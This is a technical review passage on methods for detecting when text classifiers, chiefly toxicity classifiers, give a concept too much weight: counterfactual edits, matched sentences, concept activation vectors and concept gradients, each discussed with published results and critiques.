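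Two scores can show a difference between classifiers that doesn't appear in a single importance score. SHAP, a common method that gives each word one number, gave "Muslims" nearly the same importance in the two abuse classifiers trained on Twitter data (0.39 and 0.37). But the word's sufficiency was 0.82 in the first classifier and 0.41 in the second, and they flagged 78% and 22% of the harmless sentences, respectively.

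The edited sentences varied in quality and got worse as the language model filled more blanks. Balkır and colleagues repeated the test with a mask symbol in place of the generated phrases. Sufficiency hardly changed, but the necessity of "women" in the classifier with the lowest score fell from 0.54 to 0.19. The ranking of classifiers stayed broadly the same, so the scores are better for comparing classifiers than as exact probabilities.

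These scores are harder to apply to insults because nobody knows what the sufficiency of "idiot" should be. They also measure single words, not whole concepts. In "You idiot, you absolute moron", replacing either "idiot" or "moron" still leaves an insult, so both words can have low necessity even if the concept decides the label.

### Comparing the classifier's change with a change in human ratings

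Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) solved both problems in *CEBaB*, the source of the restaurant reviews that Zhou and colleagues later skewed. They started with 2,299 reviews and paid people to edit one aspect at a time (food, service, ambiance or noise). An editor might change "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter", or leave the waiter out. Editors chose their own wording, so each edit changed a concept rather than a fixed word.

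Five other people then rated every version from one to five stars, and five labelled each aspect as positive, negative or not mentioned. In 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

Let x be a review, x′ its edited version, N the classifier's rating and r the human rating. For one edit:

- The classifier's concept effect = N(x′) − N(x)
- The true concept effect = r(x′) − r(x)

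The over-weighting, here measured in stars, is the average change in the classifier's rating over many edits minus the average change in human ratings. This test shows more directly than any other whether a concept has too much weight, because the baseline comes from people who read the same pair of texts. The same method works for insults. If removing an insult makes a comment harmless, people will label the edited comment harmless, and the classifier's score should fall by the same amount as the human label.

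Abraham and colleagues trained BERT on 1,755 of the reviews and reported the average effect of each change. The table shows the effect of going from negative to positive, both directly and as the sum of two steps: negative to not mentioned, and not mentioned to positive.

| Aspect | People, direct | BERT, direct | People, two steps | BERT, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.39 | 1.82 |
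| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

In the direct comparison, BERT gives service 45% too much weight and ambiance 37% too much. Abraham and colleagues still consider BERT's effects well aligned with the true ones. In the two-step comparison, BERT gives every aspect too little weight.

The two routes should give the same total if all the figures come from the same reviews. BERT's totals nearly agree, but the human totals differ by up to 0.55 stars, presumably because each average covers a different mix of reviews. The human averages also include the training reviews, while BERT's probably do not. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether BERT over-weights service. A fair test would calculate both effects from the same pairs, which the dataset allows.

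Single pairs are unreliable. For 176 edits, two people worked from the same review and instruction. The majority ratings of their versions usually differed by no more than one star, but that is about the size of the effect of service on the rating.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human ratings with a simulation. A set of equations determines, for example, how a nurse's gender, race and department affect the risk of violence at work, and GPT-4o writes an interview that fits the values. Changing one value and running the simulation again gives a second interview and a known true effect.

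The true effect of race was 0.48. The effect was 0.69 for Qwen 2.5, a language model trained on these interviews, and 0.35 for DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the same data. Qwen therefore appears to give race too much weight, and DeBERTa too little. However, the measure ignores the direction of each change, so erratic changes can also make a model look too sensitive.

### Matched sentences

Editing and relabelling texts is slow, so some researchers look for pairs that already exist. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, wanted to separate words that are genuine evidence for a label from spurious ones. For each occurrence of a word, they take up to five words on either side and search for the most similar context around a different word. Labels are 1 for the target class and −1 for the other. The word's effect is the average difference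 between the labels of the N matched pairs:

Effect of w = (1/N) × Σ (label of the sentence with w − label of its match)

In film reviews, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" is positive, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", is negative. Their labels differ by 2, which suggests that "refreshing" is a genuine sign of sentiment. "Under the direction of Spielberg" and its match, "under the direction of Kevin", are both positive. The difference is 0, so "Spielberg" looks spurious.

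Good matches often don't exist, and some spurious words had nearly the same average effect as genuine ones. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a second classifier on 200 to 300 words that people had labelled as genuine or spurious. It used several properties of the matches, including how similar they were. Given one genuine and one spurious word, it ranked them correctly 66% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

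The method can't detect when a classifier puts too much weight on an insult such as "idiot", because the word is a real sign of toxicity whatever its weight. But the formula uses only the true labels, so it estimates the effect a word should have. Running a classifier on the same pairs would give the effect the classifier has learned, and the difference between the two effects would be a rough estimate of over-weighting that takes little effort to compute.

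Abraham and colleagues used their edited reviews to test several methods for estimating how concepts affect a classifier's predictions. A simple baseline called matching, which replaces the edited review with another review that has the same aspect labels, did as well as or better than almost all the more complicated methods. Its error in the direction of BERT's effects was 0.61, compared with 1.00 for both random guesses and a method based on concept activation vectors.

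### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write the edits. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses Claude Opus to change or remove a person's gender in texts about lawyers and paralegals. The model has to edit pronouns, titles, first names and the names in email addresses. Deleting only the words on a short list would leave many of these signs of gender in place.

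The best evidence on the quality of language models' edits is mixed. Earlier research on the restaurant reviews found that these edits estimated concept effects better than matching did. Toker and colleagues found the opposite on their simulated texts, with an average error of 0.55 for Gemini 1.5 Pro's edits and 0.34 for the best matching method. They suggest that the restaurant reviews favoured language models because models and human editors both make small changes to short texts.

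The result may matter less for over-weighting than it seems. In the simulation, changing one concept also changes whatever depends on it. A new gender can lead to a different department, for example, so an editor who changes only the gender gets a wrong answer. But to measure the weight of an insult by itself, one would want to keep the profanity and the topic the same.

The instructions to the model also matter. Toker and colleagues had Gemini edit personal statements by job applicants. When they told it simply to change one concept, the edits scored 0.49 for ranking concept effects in the right order. Also telling it to keep all other concepts fixed raised the score to 0.58. Their main experiments used a more elaborate instruction, although it scored only 0.54 in this comparison.

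Ravuru and Srivastava, whose edits gave the 66-point drop for derogatory terms, had a reviewer check 100 edits that a language model had already accepted. The reviewer found that 98 had removed the intended feature and 94 had kept the true label, including 49 of the 50 edited news comments. These results are good, but they come from one reviewer and only five edits per feature, and they don't cover the edits that the language model rejected.

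### Edits that change too much

Even careful human editors can change more than the intended concept. One pair in the restaurant data is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" By majority vote, annotators labeled the first as negative about the ambiance and the second as not mentioning it. The pair therefore counts as a change in ambiance alone, but the rating goes from one star to five because the reviewer's whole opinion has changed.

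A check for side effects would catch some of these cases. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) describes one that tests whether a papaya's colour has stayed the same after a language model changes how soft the papaya is. The check covers only concepts the researchers have listed, so it could still miss a general change of mood, as in the Shorebreak pair.

Repeated editing can also make a text unnatural. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise a text until a classifier changes its label. In one example, the model had to edit "A man making designs in the dirt outside" to contradict a description of the same scene. Its second attempt, about a man cleaning a carpet indoors, changed the label but replaced the scene entirely. By the fourth attempt, the sentence mentioned both men and included the phrase "total contradiction to the original scene", and the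 classifier had returned to its first label. A classifier may react to such a sentence because it is strange, regardless of the concept it contains.

Edits meant to reverse a label sometimes fail. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four language models all misclassified 170 texts from a published set of edited pairs, far more than the 0.14 expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 83 had been edited from negative to positive, and the models' explanations cited leftover negativity or sarcasm. The models may share a weakness, but some of the edited texts are probably still negative.

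Removing an insult from a comment often changes its true label. Ravuru and Srivastava reject edits that do this, but that leaves only comments that are also toxic for another reason, and these may be unusual. Even the accepted edits can make a comment milder, so some drop in the classifier's score is still correct.

Having people label each edited comment would show how large the drop should be. Abraham and colleagues paid $0.25 for an edit and $0.35 for ten ratings. At those rates, editing 400 comments and having five people rate both versions would cost about $240, though people who read abuse all day should earn more.

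## Concept activation vectors: measuring direction and strength inside the model

Challenge sets and edited comments both need people to judge whether each text is abusive. Researchers with access to a classifier's internals can skip that step by measuring how the score changes when a text's representation moves towards a concept. This requires example texts that express the concept, but the examples don't need toxicity labels.

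The direction of that movement is the concept activation vector (CAV). Been Kim and colleagues introduced the method, "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV), for image classifiers in 2018. In their standard example, they measure how much stripes matter when a classifier recognises a zebra.

### How the method works

For a text classifier, the method has five steps:

1. Collect texts that express the concept, such as insults, and a set of random texts.
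2. Run all of them through the classifier and record their representations. In the studies below, these come from the end of the model, just before the part that calculates the score.
3. Fit a linear separator, which is a flat boundary with most of the concept texts on one side and most of the random texts on the other.
4. Take the boundary's normal vector, an arrow at right angles to it that points towards the concept texts. This is the CAV.
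5. For each text in a set of ordinary texts, calculate how fast the log-odds of the target class rise when its representation moves a tiny step along the CAV.

The last step gives a derivative for every text x:

S(x) = ∇h(r) · v

Here v is the CAV, r is the representation of x, and h is the part of the classifier that turns r into log-odds. The gradient ∇h(r) lists how fast the log-odds rise with each number in r. A positive S(x) means a little more of the concept would raise the log-odds of "toxic".

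Two scores summarise the derivatives:

- TCAV_dir = number of texts with S(x) > 0 ÷ number of all texts
- TCAV_mag = sum of the positive S(x) ÷ number of all texts

If the derivatives for five texts are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, TCAV_dir is 3/5 = 0.6 and TCAV_mag is 0.6/5 = 0.12. TCAV_dir is the original 2018 score. Nejadgholi and colleagues added TCAV_mag in 2023 to measure over-reliance on a concept.

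Even a vector calculated from a meaningless set of texts gives some score. Researchers therefore calculate many vectors from different samples of the concept texts, then do the same with sets of random texts. A t-test shows whether the two sets of scores differ by more than chance.

### Why direction is not enough

Suppose a classifier represents each comment by two numbers, one for insults and one for context, and an insult raises the first number by 4. In the worked example, the correct concept weight was 2.20, or 0.55 per unit of the first number. The skewed training set produced an excessive weight of 5.60, or 1.40 per unit. The CAV points along the first number, so the derivative for every text is 0.55 in the classifier with the correct weight and 1.40 in the one with the excessive weight.

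TCAV_dir is 1 for both classifiers, which shows that they associate insults with abuse, as a good classifier should. TCAV_mag is 0.55 for one and 1.40 for the other, so it reflects the excess weight. But we can only tell that 1.40 is too high by comparing it with the 0.55, which comes from the true labels.

### Strength scores for the three classifiers

In 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated both scores for the three classifiers they had tested with challenge sets: Jigsaw, Civil Comments and TweetEval. The first concept was again describing a protected group with negative-emotion words. The researchers generated sentences of the form "[group] are [emotion word]", using HateCheck's seven groups and 368 disgust and anger words from a published lexicon. Each vector separated 50 of these sentences from 200 random tweets, and they took the derivatives at 2,000 tweets. The table gives averages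 over the vectors.

| Classifier | TCAV_dir, concept | TCAV_dir, random | TCAV_mag, concept | TCAV_mag, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

TweetEval is the only classifier in which the concept is significantly above random on both scores. In Jigsaw, the direction is always positive, but the concept has no more strength than random tweets. In Civil Comments, the strength differs significantly from random, but the direction doesn't.

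The second test used sentences of the form "They are [emotion word]" and separate vectors for four emotions. The table shows TCAV_mag, with TCAV_dir in brackets.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.05 (0.48) | 0.02 (0.26) | 0.02 (0.31) | 0.01 (0.19) |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 (0.98) | 0.05 (0.93) | 0.03 (0.91) | 0.05 (0.95) |
| TweetEval | 0.20 (1.00) | 0.17 (1.00) | 0.11 (1.00) | 0.13 (1.00) |

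TweetEval is the worst classifier on both the concept vectors and the challenge sets, but the two methods rank the other two classifiers differently for all four emotions. For disgust, Civil Comments has the higher False_Suff, the challenge-set measure (0.13 against 0.08), but the lower TCAV_mag (0.05 against 0.08). Nejadgholi and colleagues nevertheless say that the two sets of results agree, and they prefer the vectors because nobody has to write and label test sentences.

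The agreement about TweetEval is weak support for the method, because two unrelated rankings of three classifiers would put the same one last a third of the time.

TCAV_mag doesn't track how False_Suff differs between emotions either. In both Jigsaw and Civil Comments, disgust has the highest TCAV_mag and the lowest False_Suff. The correlation between the two measures is about −0.57 across both classifiers, but eight pairs of values are too few to establish a negative relationship. The challenge set for disgust may explain this pattern, because a classifier that reacts strongly to insulting words can do well on that set.

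Part of the disagreement about Jigsaw and Civil Comments comes from the formula. TCAV_mag is TCAV_dir multiplied by the average positive derivative, so a classifier gets a low value if few of its derivatives are positive, however large those few are. Dividing TCAV_mag by TCAV_dir gives the average positive derivative alone:

- Disgust: 0.10 for Civil Comments, 0.08 for Jigsaw
- Anger: 0.08 and 0.05
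- Sadness: 0.06 and 0.03
- Fear: 0.05 and 0.05

Now Civil Comments has the higher value for three emotions, as it does on the challenge sets. These ratios are rough because the published scores have only two decimal places. Still, the ranking changes with this detail of the formula, so it is not a safe basis for choosing between the two classifiers.

The word lists are another weakness because they mix words that insult people with words for what people feel. For example, "abhorrent" and "infuriated" both count as anger, so one vector has to represent both kinds of word. The low TCAV_dir for anger in Civil Comments may mean only that many of the words on the list aren't insults.

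### Sentiment in the Civil Comments classifier

A year earlier, in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined the same Civil Comments classifier with a different kind of vector, which they computed by averaging the representations of 50 concept sentences instead of fitting a separator. The sentences had the form "They are [adjective]", with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment. Their controls were profane words in the same template and a set of random tweets.

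They also tested the concepts more directly by adding the sentences to the end of random tweets and measuring how much the toxicity probability changed. For example, the classifier gave "I saw these people." a probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raised it to 0.56, while "They are wonderful." left it at 0.01.

| Concept | TCAV_dir for toxicity | Average change in toxicity probability |
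|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Negative | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.01 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −0.01 |
| Profanity | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Random tweets | 0 | 0.03 |

The same concepts matter in both columns. The columns don't show whether the classifier gives negative sentiment too much weight, because the added sentences have no label of their own. "They are terrible" is harmless if it refers to computers but may be toxic if it refers to immigrants.

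The results also fit poorly with those from the 2023 study, where the same classifier's TCAV_dir for disgust was 0.48, not significantly different from random, and the scores for the other emotions were lower still. The two studies used different word lists, but they also made the vectors differently. Whether this classifier counts as sensitive to negative words seems to depend partly on how the vectors are made.

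The researchers also combined the very negative and very positive adjectives into one concept. Adding sentences with these adjectives to tweets raised the toxicity probability by 0.11 on average, almost as much as the negative adjectives alone did. But TCAV_dir was only 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the negative adjectives. Nejadgholi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the score identifies concepts that the classifier has learned as a coherent whole. But it can also miss over-weighting, because TCAV_dir can be close to zero when half the words on a list affect the classifier strongly and the other half don't.

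The clearest evidence of a fault came when the researchers replaced "They" with the names of groups. With "these people", the pattern was the same as before, and with "these things", no level of sentiment had an effect. But with most groups, even neutral adjectives gave high scores for toxicity and insult. The scores for gay people, Black people and Muslims stayed high even with positive adjectives, so a sentence such as "Black people are wonderful" makes the classifier more likely to label a comment toxic. With disabled people, the classifier wasn't sensitive even to very negative adjectives.

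The vectors revealed a bias that remained despite the classifier's fairness training. Detecting it required no estimated baseline, because praise for a group should not make a comment more toxic. For a relevant concept such as insult, however, the right score is unknown.

### The degree of explicitness

Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the opposite error, abuse that a classifier misses. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested it on two sets of tweets that included anti-Asian abuse. The classifier recognised 78% of the abusive tweets in the set where about 85% of the abuse was explicit, but 21% in the set where about 8% was explicit. It missed, for example, "the chinavirus is a biological attack initiated by china".

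The vectors showed a similar gap. For the Wikipedia classifier, TCAV_dir was 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse, 0.32 for implicit abuse from the first set and 0.00 for implicit abuse from the second. A classifier trained on the second set scored 0.90, 0.70 and 0.87 on the same three. The researchers don't count the 0.32 as significantly different from random. It is an average over 1,000 vectors, and would be more than 20 standard errors above the random score if the vectors were independent. But they all come from the same 100 tweets, so they aren't independent, and a t-test on such vectors is hard to interpret.

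To find implicit abuse among unlabelled texts, the researchers devised a score called the degree of explicitness:

1. Take two examples of explicit abuse and the new text.
2. Average their three representations to make a vector.
3. Calculate TCAV_dir for this vector.
4. Repeat with other pairs of explicit examples and average the results.

If the new text is explicitly abusive, the score stays close to 1. Otherwise the text moves the vector away from explicit abuse, and the score falls.

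The researchers added the tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia training data and retrained the classifier. For comparison, they added the tweets on which the classifier was least confident. The table gives F1 scores for the best version of each method.

| Tweets added | F1, mostly implicit abuse | F1, Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 least explicit | 0.61 | 0.82 |
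| 4,000 least confident | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Choosing by explicitness gave the best results with the fewest tweets, and it didn't make the classifier worse on Wikipedia comments. Most of the gain on the new tweets came from recognising more of the abuse, but the classifier wrongly flagged somewhat more harmless tweets than the one retrained on low-confidence tweets.

Nejadgholi and colleagues also compared the scores with the original classifier's errors. The classifier missed abusive tweets with a low degree of explicitness and wrongly flagged harmless tweets with a high degree. It classified harmless tweets with a low degree and abusive tweets with a high degree correctly. We would expect this pattern if the classifier gave explicit language so much weight that it decided the label.

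But the degree of explicitness may measure little more than the classifier's own toxicity score. For the 0.32 above, the standard deviation across vectors was 0.44, close to the highest possible value of 0.47, so most vectors must have given nearly all texts the same sign. This suggests that the gradient has much the same direction for every text. If so, the sign for an average of three texts depends on how much each adds to the log-odds. Two of the three are always explicit abuse, so the result depends mainly on the log-odds of the new text. Tweets with a low degree of explicitness would then be the ones the classifier labels harmless, and any abuse among them would by definition be abuse that it missed.

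This would also explain why the classifier's confidence couldn't separate implicit from explicit abuse. Its confidence is the same for an abusive tweet scored at 0.02 as for one scored at 0.98. A better comparison would be to add the tweets with the lowest toxicity scores, which requires no concept vector.

### How stable the vectors are

The 2022 studies used averages because linear separators had proved unreliable. Nejadgholi and colleagues found that the choice of random texts affected the separators so much that they couldn't reproduce their results. They returned to separators in 2023, and the random concepts still varied widely. For Civil Comments, the random concepts' TCAV_dir scores had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, where the largest possible standard deviation is 0.5.

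Averages are more stable, but they include whatever all texts have in common. A vector for random tweets should have no consistent effect, which would give a TCAV_dir of about 0.5, but in both 2022 studies the score was 0. Taken literally, this means that moving towards an average tweet makes nearly every text less toxic, yet adding random tweets to other tweets raised the toxicity probability by 0.03. A concept's effect has to outweigh that of the shared part before the concept gets a positive score, so a concept with a weak effect may still score 0. Subtracting the average of the random texts from the average of the concept texts would remove the shared part.

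In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the vector due to the choice of random texts falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random texts. Using four times as many random texts therefore halves the vector's typical fluctuation. Their experiments with images, tables, text and multimodal data support this. The derivatives become more stable at the same rate.

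However, TCAV_dir may not become more stable, because it counts only the signs of the derivatives. If many derivatives are close to zero, tiny changes in the vector can still flip their signs. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the same analysis could give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging over several runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the count of signs with a smooth curve. Each text contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets the curve's steepness. With α = 10, derivatives of −0.001 and 0.001 contribute 0.496 and 0.504, where TCAV_dir would count 0 and 1. A derivative of 0.3 contributes 0.999. Schnoor and colleagues also question the usual practice of dividing the texts among many vectors, since a single vector fitted to all the texts is more accurate.

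With one choice of α, the new score is the probability that the concept's influence is positive. This makes it a better measure of direction, but a classifier that gives insults the correct weight and one that gives them too much could both score close to 1.

TCAV_mag doesn't have the problem with signs, because a derivative close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum. But it ignores negative derivatives, so random fluctuations push it up. If half the derivatives are 0.1 and half are −0.1, their average is zero, but TCAV_mag is 0.05, which is also its value for random concepts on Jigsaw. Averaging all the derivatives, including the negative ones, would avoid this upward bias.

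Concept vectors can have faults that a larger sample of random texts won't correct. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier research in which the vector for the same concept had different directions in different layers of a model and with different sets of example texts. The vectors also overlapped with those for related concepts. An "insult" vector may therefore include some anger or profanity, and a high score could come from any of the three.

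### Comparing strength across classifiers

TCAV_mag also depends on the scale of the numbers inside a classifier. Suppose the classifier with the excess weight represented an insult by a change of 8 instead of 4, and added 0.70 to the score per unit instead of 1.40. It would give every comment the same score, but its TCAV_mag would be half as large.

TCAV_mag also depends on the scale of the classifier's output. Doubling all of a classifier's log-odds would double its TCAV_mag without changing the labels it assigns at a threshold of 0.5. A high value may therefore come from a classifier that gives extreme scores to everything.

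Nejadgholi and colleagues advise using their scores only to compare classifiers, not as absolute measures, and add that a low score doesn't prove a classifier has no flaws. But differences in the scale of the derivatives are a problem for such comparisons. TweetEval's high values could partly reflect its scale, although its random concepts had a TCAV_mag of only 0.01, lower than Jigsaw's 0.05, and one would expect a higher value if all of TweetEval's derivatives were large.

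The scale of the output does not affect the t-test against random concepts, because both sets of scores come from the same classifier. The test shows whether a concept has more influence than random texts, but not how much more. Multiplying each derivative by the distance between texts with and without the concept would give an estimate of the concept's influence in log-odds. In the example, this is 1.40 × 4 = 5.60 for the first version of the classifier and 0.70 × 8 = 5.60 for the second, which is the concept weight in both cases. With a real classifier, this works only if the derivative stays roughly constant over that distance.

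### When the concept and the class share a direction

A single vector can represent a concept only if a flat boundary separates texts with the concept from texts without it. For example, one vector badly represents a concept that combines very negative and very positive adjectives. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that such a boundary may not exist and suggest non-linear boundaries. Concept gradients, a later method, don't require a flat boundary.

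More seriously, the vector may represent the target class instead of the concept. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, trained three 12-layer models to recognise toxic Wikipedia comments. At each layer, they grouped the representations of words and whole comments into 600 clusters by similarity. They called a cluster class-based if more than 90% of its members came from comments with the same label. The table shows the number of class-based clusters.

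| Model | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63 | 95 | 529 |
| RoBERTa | 79 | 531 | 594 |
| XLM-R | 47 | 468 | 578 |

At layer 6, the models group texts mostly by properties other than class. At the last layer, 99% of RoBERTa's clusters are class-based, and the share is 95% for sentiment in film reviews. Training for the task probably causes much of this grouping by class. For Llama 2, which the researchers used without further training, the paper's table lists 90 of 199 last-layer clusters (45%) as class-based, but its text gives 83%.

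Nejadgholi and colleagues studied only RoBERTa-based classifiers and took their concept vectors from the end of the model. If a classifier flags most of the insults but few of the random tweets, the separator between the two sets may just find the boundary between "toxic" and "non-toxic". The "insult" vector would then be the "toxic" direction. Its TCAV_dir would be close to 1 however much weight the classifier puts on insults, and its TCAV_mag would measure only how steeply the toxicity score rises in general. Vectors for profanity or anger would look almost the same as the insult vector.

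Yu and colleagues also tested how much the clusters affect the label. For each comment, they took the cluster most relevant to the prediction and subtracted its average from the comment's representation in RoBERTa's last layer. This changed 46% of the toxicity labels, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed 0.13%. But since nearly all the clusters are class-based, the subtraction may have removed the class itself rather than a concept.

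The sentiment study provides some evidence that concept and class don't always merge. Its vectors for very negative adjectives had a TCAV_dir of 0.87 for the "toxicity" label but 0 for "obscene", while the profanity vectors scored 0.88 and 0.75. The two sets of vectors must therefore point in different directions. That classifier learned to predict several subtypes of toxicity, which encourages it to represent profanity and negative sentiment separately. The Jigsaw and TweetEval classifiers predict only one label, so their training encourages this separation less.

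Researchers could take the vectors from an earlier layer, where fewer clusters are class-based, but the result may depend on which layer they choose. They could also match the example texts by label, comparing harmless insults with other harmless comments and abusive insults with other abusive comments, so that toxicity could not separate the two sets. But this would require toxicity labels, and avoiding those was the main reason to use the vectors.

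## Concept gradients and the words behind the errors

Concept activation vectors need a flat boundary between texts with and without a concept. In *Concept Gradients*, Bai, Yeh and colleagues (2023) replace the vector with a second neural network trained to recognise the concept, so the boundary can have any shape. Garg and colleagues used this method to look for over-attribution in a toxicity classifier, then tried to find the words that caused the classifier's errors.

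### From two models to one derivative

The method uses two models that read the same representation r of a text. The target model f is the classifier under study, and its output here is the log-odds of "toxic". The concept model g scores the text for a concept, such as insult. Researchers usually make g by copying f and training the copy further on texts with concept labels.

Suppose first that r is a single number. If r rises by one unit, the log-odds of "toxic" rise by 1.40 and the insult score rises by 0.25. Raising the insult score by a full unit therefore takes four units of r, which adds 5.60 to the log-odds. This is the chain rule:

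df/dg = (df/dr) ÷ (dg/dr) = 1.40 ÷ 0.25 = 5.60

A real representation has hundreds of numbers, and many different steps would raise the insult score by the same small amount ε. Bai and colleagues take the shortest one. It runs along the gradient ∇g, which lists how fast the insult score rises with each number in r:

- Shortest step that raises g by ε: ε∇g ÷ ‖∇g‖²
- Resulting change in f: ε(∇g · ∇f) ÷ ‖∇g‖²

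Dividing by ε gives the concept gradient (CG):

CG = (∇g · ∇f) ÷ ‖∇g‖²

The shortest step is meant to leave everything else unchanged. In an example from the paper, a model's output is colour minus shape, and the concept is colour. Changing only the colour gives a concept gradient of 1, which is correct. A longer step that also changed the shape by 0.5 for each unit of colour would give 0.5.

But the shortest step towards one concept leaves another unchanged only if their gradients are at right angles. If a classifier represents insults and anger in overlapping ways, a small step towards insult is also a small step towards anger, so the effect attributed to insult includes some of the effect of anger.

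### Scale

With activation vectors, a classifier that represents insults by larger numbers gets a smaller derivative. The concept gradient corrects this by dividing by ‖∇g‖². If the classifier in the worked example represents an insult by a change of 8 instead of 4, the log-odds rise by 0.70 per unit and the insult score rises by 0.125. The concept gradient is then 0.70 ÷ 0.125 = 5.60, as before.

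Bai and colleagues show that the wrong scaling can even reverse a ranking. Their model's output is y = 0.1c₀ + c₁, so the second concept has ten times the effect of the first. One layer stores c₀ as h₀ = c₀/100 and c₁ unchanged as h₁. In terms of this layer, y = 10h₀ + h₁.

| Concept | True effect | Gradient of concept | Activation vector score | Concept gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 0.1 | (100, 0) | 10 | 0.1 |
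| c₁ | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The activation vector score divides the product of the two gradients by the length of the concept's gradient (1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 for c₀). Only the concept gradient, which divides the same product by the square of that length (1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1), recovers the true effects.

Such extreme scaling may be rare in practice. On bird photographs, Bai and colleagues compared four ways of scaling the same product, including no scaling, and all four ranked the concepts about equally well. However, over-weighting depends on the size of a concept's effect, and a method can rank concepts correctly while getting all the sizes wrong.

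A concept gradient also depends on the units of the concept score. The value of 5.60 is for a score that runs from 0 for no insult to 1 for a clear one. If g returned log-odds that ran from −5 to 5, the same classifier would have a concept gradient of 0.56. Two concepts with equal effects can therefore have different concept gradients if one concept model gives more extreme scores. A higher value for insults than for threats may not mean that the classifier relies more on insults.

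### One concept at a time or all together

A researcher with several concepts can calculate a separate gradient for each one or treat the concepts as a group. The group version estimates the effect of changing one concept while the others stay fixed, but it can give strange results when concepts overlap.

When two concepts are nearly the same, their concept gradients can differ greatly depending on whether they are calculated separately or together. For the output y = x₀ + x₁ and the concepts c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁, the gradients calculated separately are 1 for c₀ and 1.09 for c₁ (the paper gives 1.01). Calculated together, they are −9 and 10, because y = −9c₀ + 10c₁. Both results are mathematically correct. The −9 is negative because raising c₀ while holding c₁ fixed requires a large drop in x₁, which lowers y.

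Bai and colleagues tested both versions on the bird photographs. When they calculated the gradients separately, 61% of the 30 concepts with the highest gradients for a photograph were among the bird's labelled attributes, compared with 35% when they calculated the gradients together. Garg and colleagues also found that calculating them together gave worse results, and they used separate gradients.

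Computing a separate gradient for each concept is a problem in toxicity classification, where insults and obscenities often occur in the same comment. If a classifier responds only to insults, obscenity can still get a high concept gradient because the representations of the two concepts overlap. A high gradient for obscenity therefore doesn't show that removing the obscenities would change the label.

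### How well the method works

The clearest test comes from an earlier version of the paper, *Concept Gradient*, by Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022). They trained a small network to compute a weighted sum of two sine curves, with the curves as the concepts and the weights (0.36 and 0.23) as their true effects. Concept gradients estimated these effects with a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.0347 for activation vectors at their best layer. The typical error was therefore 0.06 for the gradients and 0.19 for the vectors, which is nearly as large as the smaller effect.

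The main test used about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour as concepts. For three image classifiers, 61% to 64% of the 30 concepts that concept gradients ranked highest for a photograph were among its labelled attributes, compared with 53% to 56% for activation vectors. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the 2022 version reported 98% for one of the classifiers on what appears to be the same measure.

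The bird test also doesn't measure concept weight, because it counts a concept as important if people say the bird has it, whether or not the classifier uses it. If a classifier recognised a species by its wings and ignored its bill, a method that correctly gave the bill a low score would do worse on the test.

The choice of method can change the sign of a result. Bai and colleagues also explained a model that predicts whether heart attack patients will die, using complications as concepts. Chronic heart failure, which is often fatal, had an average concept gradient of 3.27 but an activation vector score of −1.26. The gradient is consistent with the medical literature, but that literature describes the disease and is only indirect evidence about the model.

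The results also depend heavily on how closely g resembles f. When both models had the same architecture, 87% of the top 30 concepts for one classifier were correct, compared with 49% to 54% when g had a different architecture. Starting g from general image weights instead of from f lowered the share correct from 87% to 58%. Bai and colleagues conclude that researchers should start g as a copy of f and retrain only as many layers as it needs to recognise the concept.

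For toxicity, this advice carries a risk that activation vectors also have. If further training changes only the last layer, the copy may learn to recognise insults largely by recognising toxicity. Concept gradients may also have little advantage over activation vectors near the end of a network. Bai and colleagues note that the two methods are equivalent, apart from scale, at a final linear layer.

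### A toxicity classifier and its concept models

Garg and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 36,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and tested it on another 10,000 with the same balance. It classified 97.68% of the test comments correctly, wrongly flagged 71 harmless ones and missed 161 toxic ones. (The paper's text gives 141 missed comments, but only 161 fits its total of 232 errors.)

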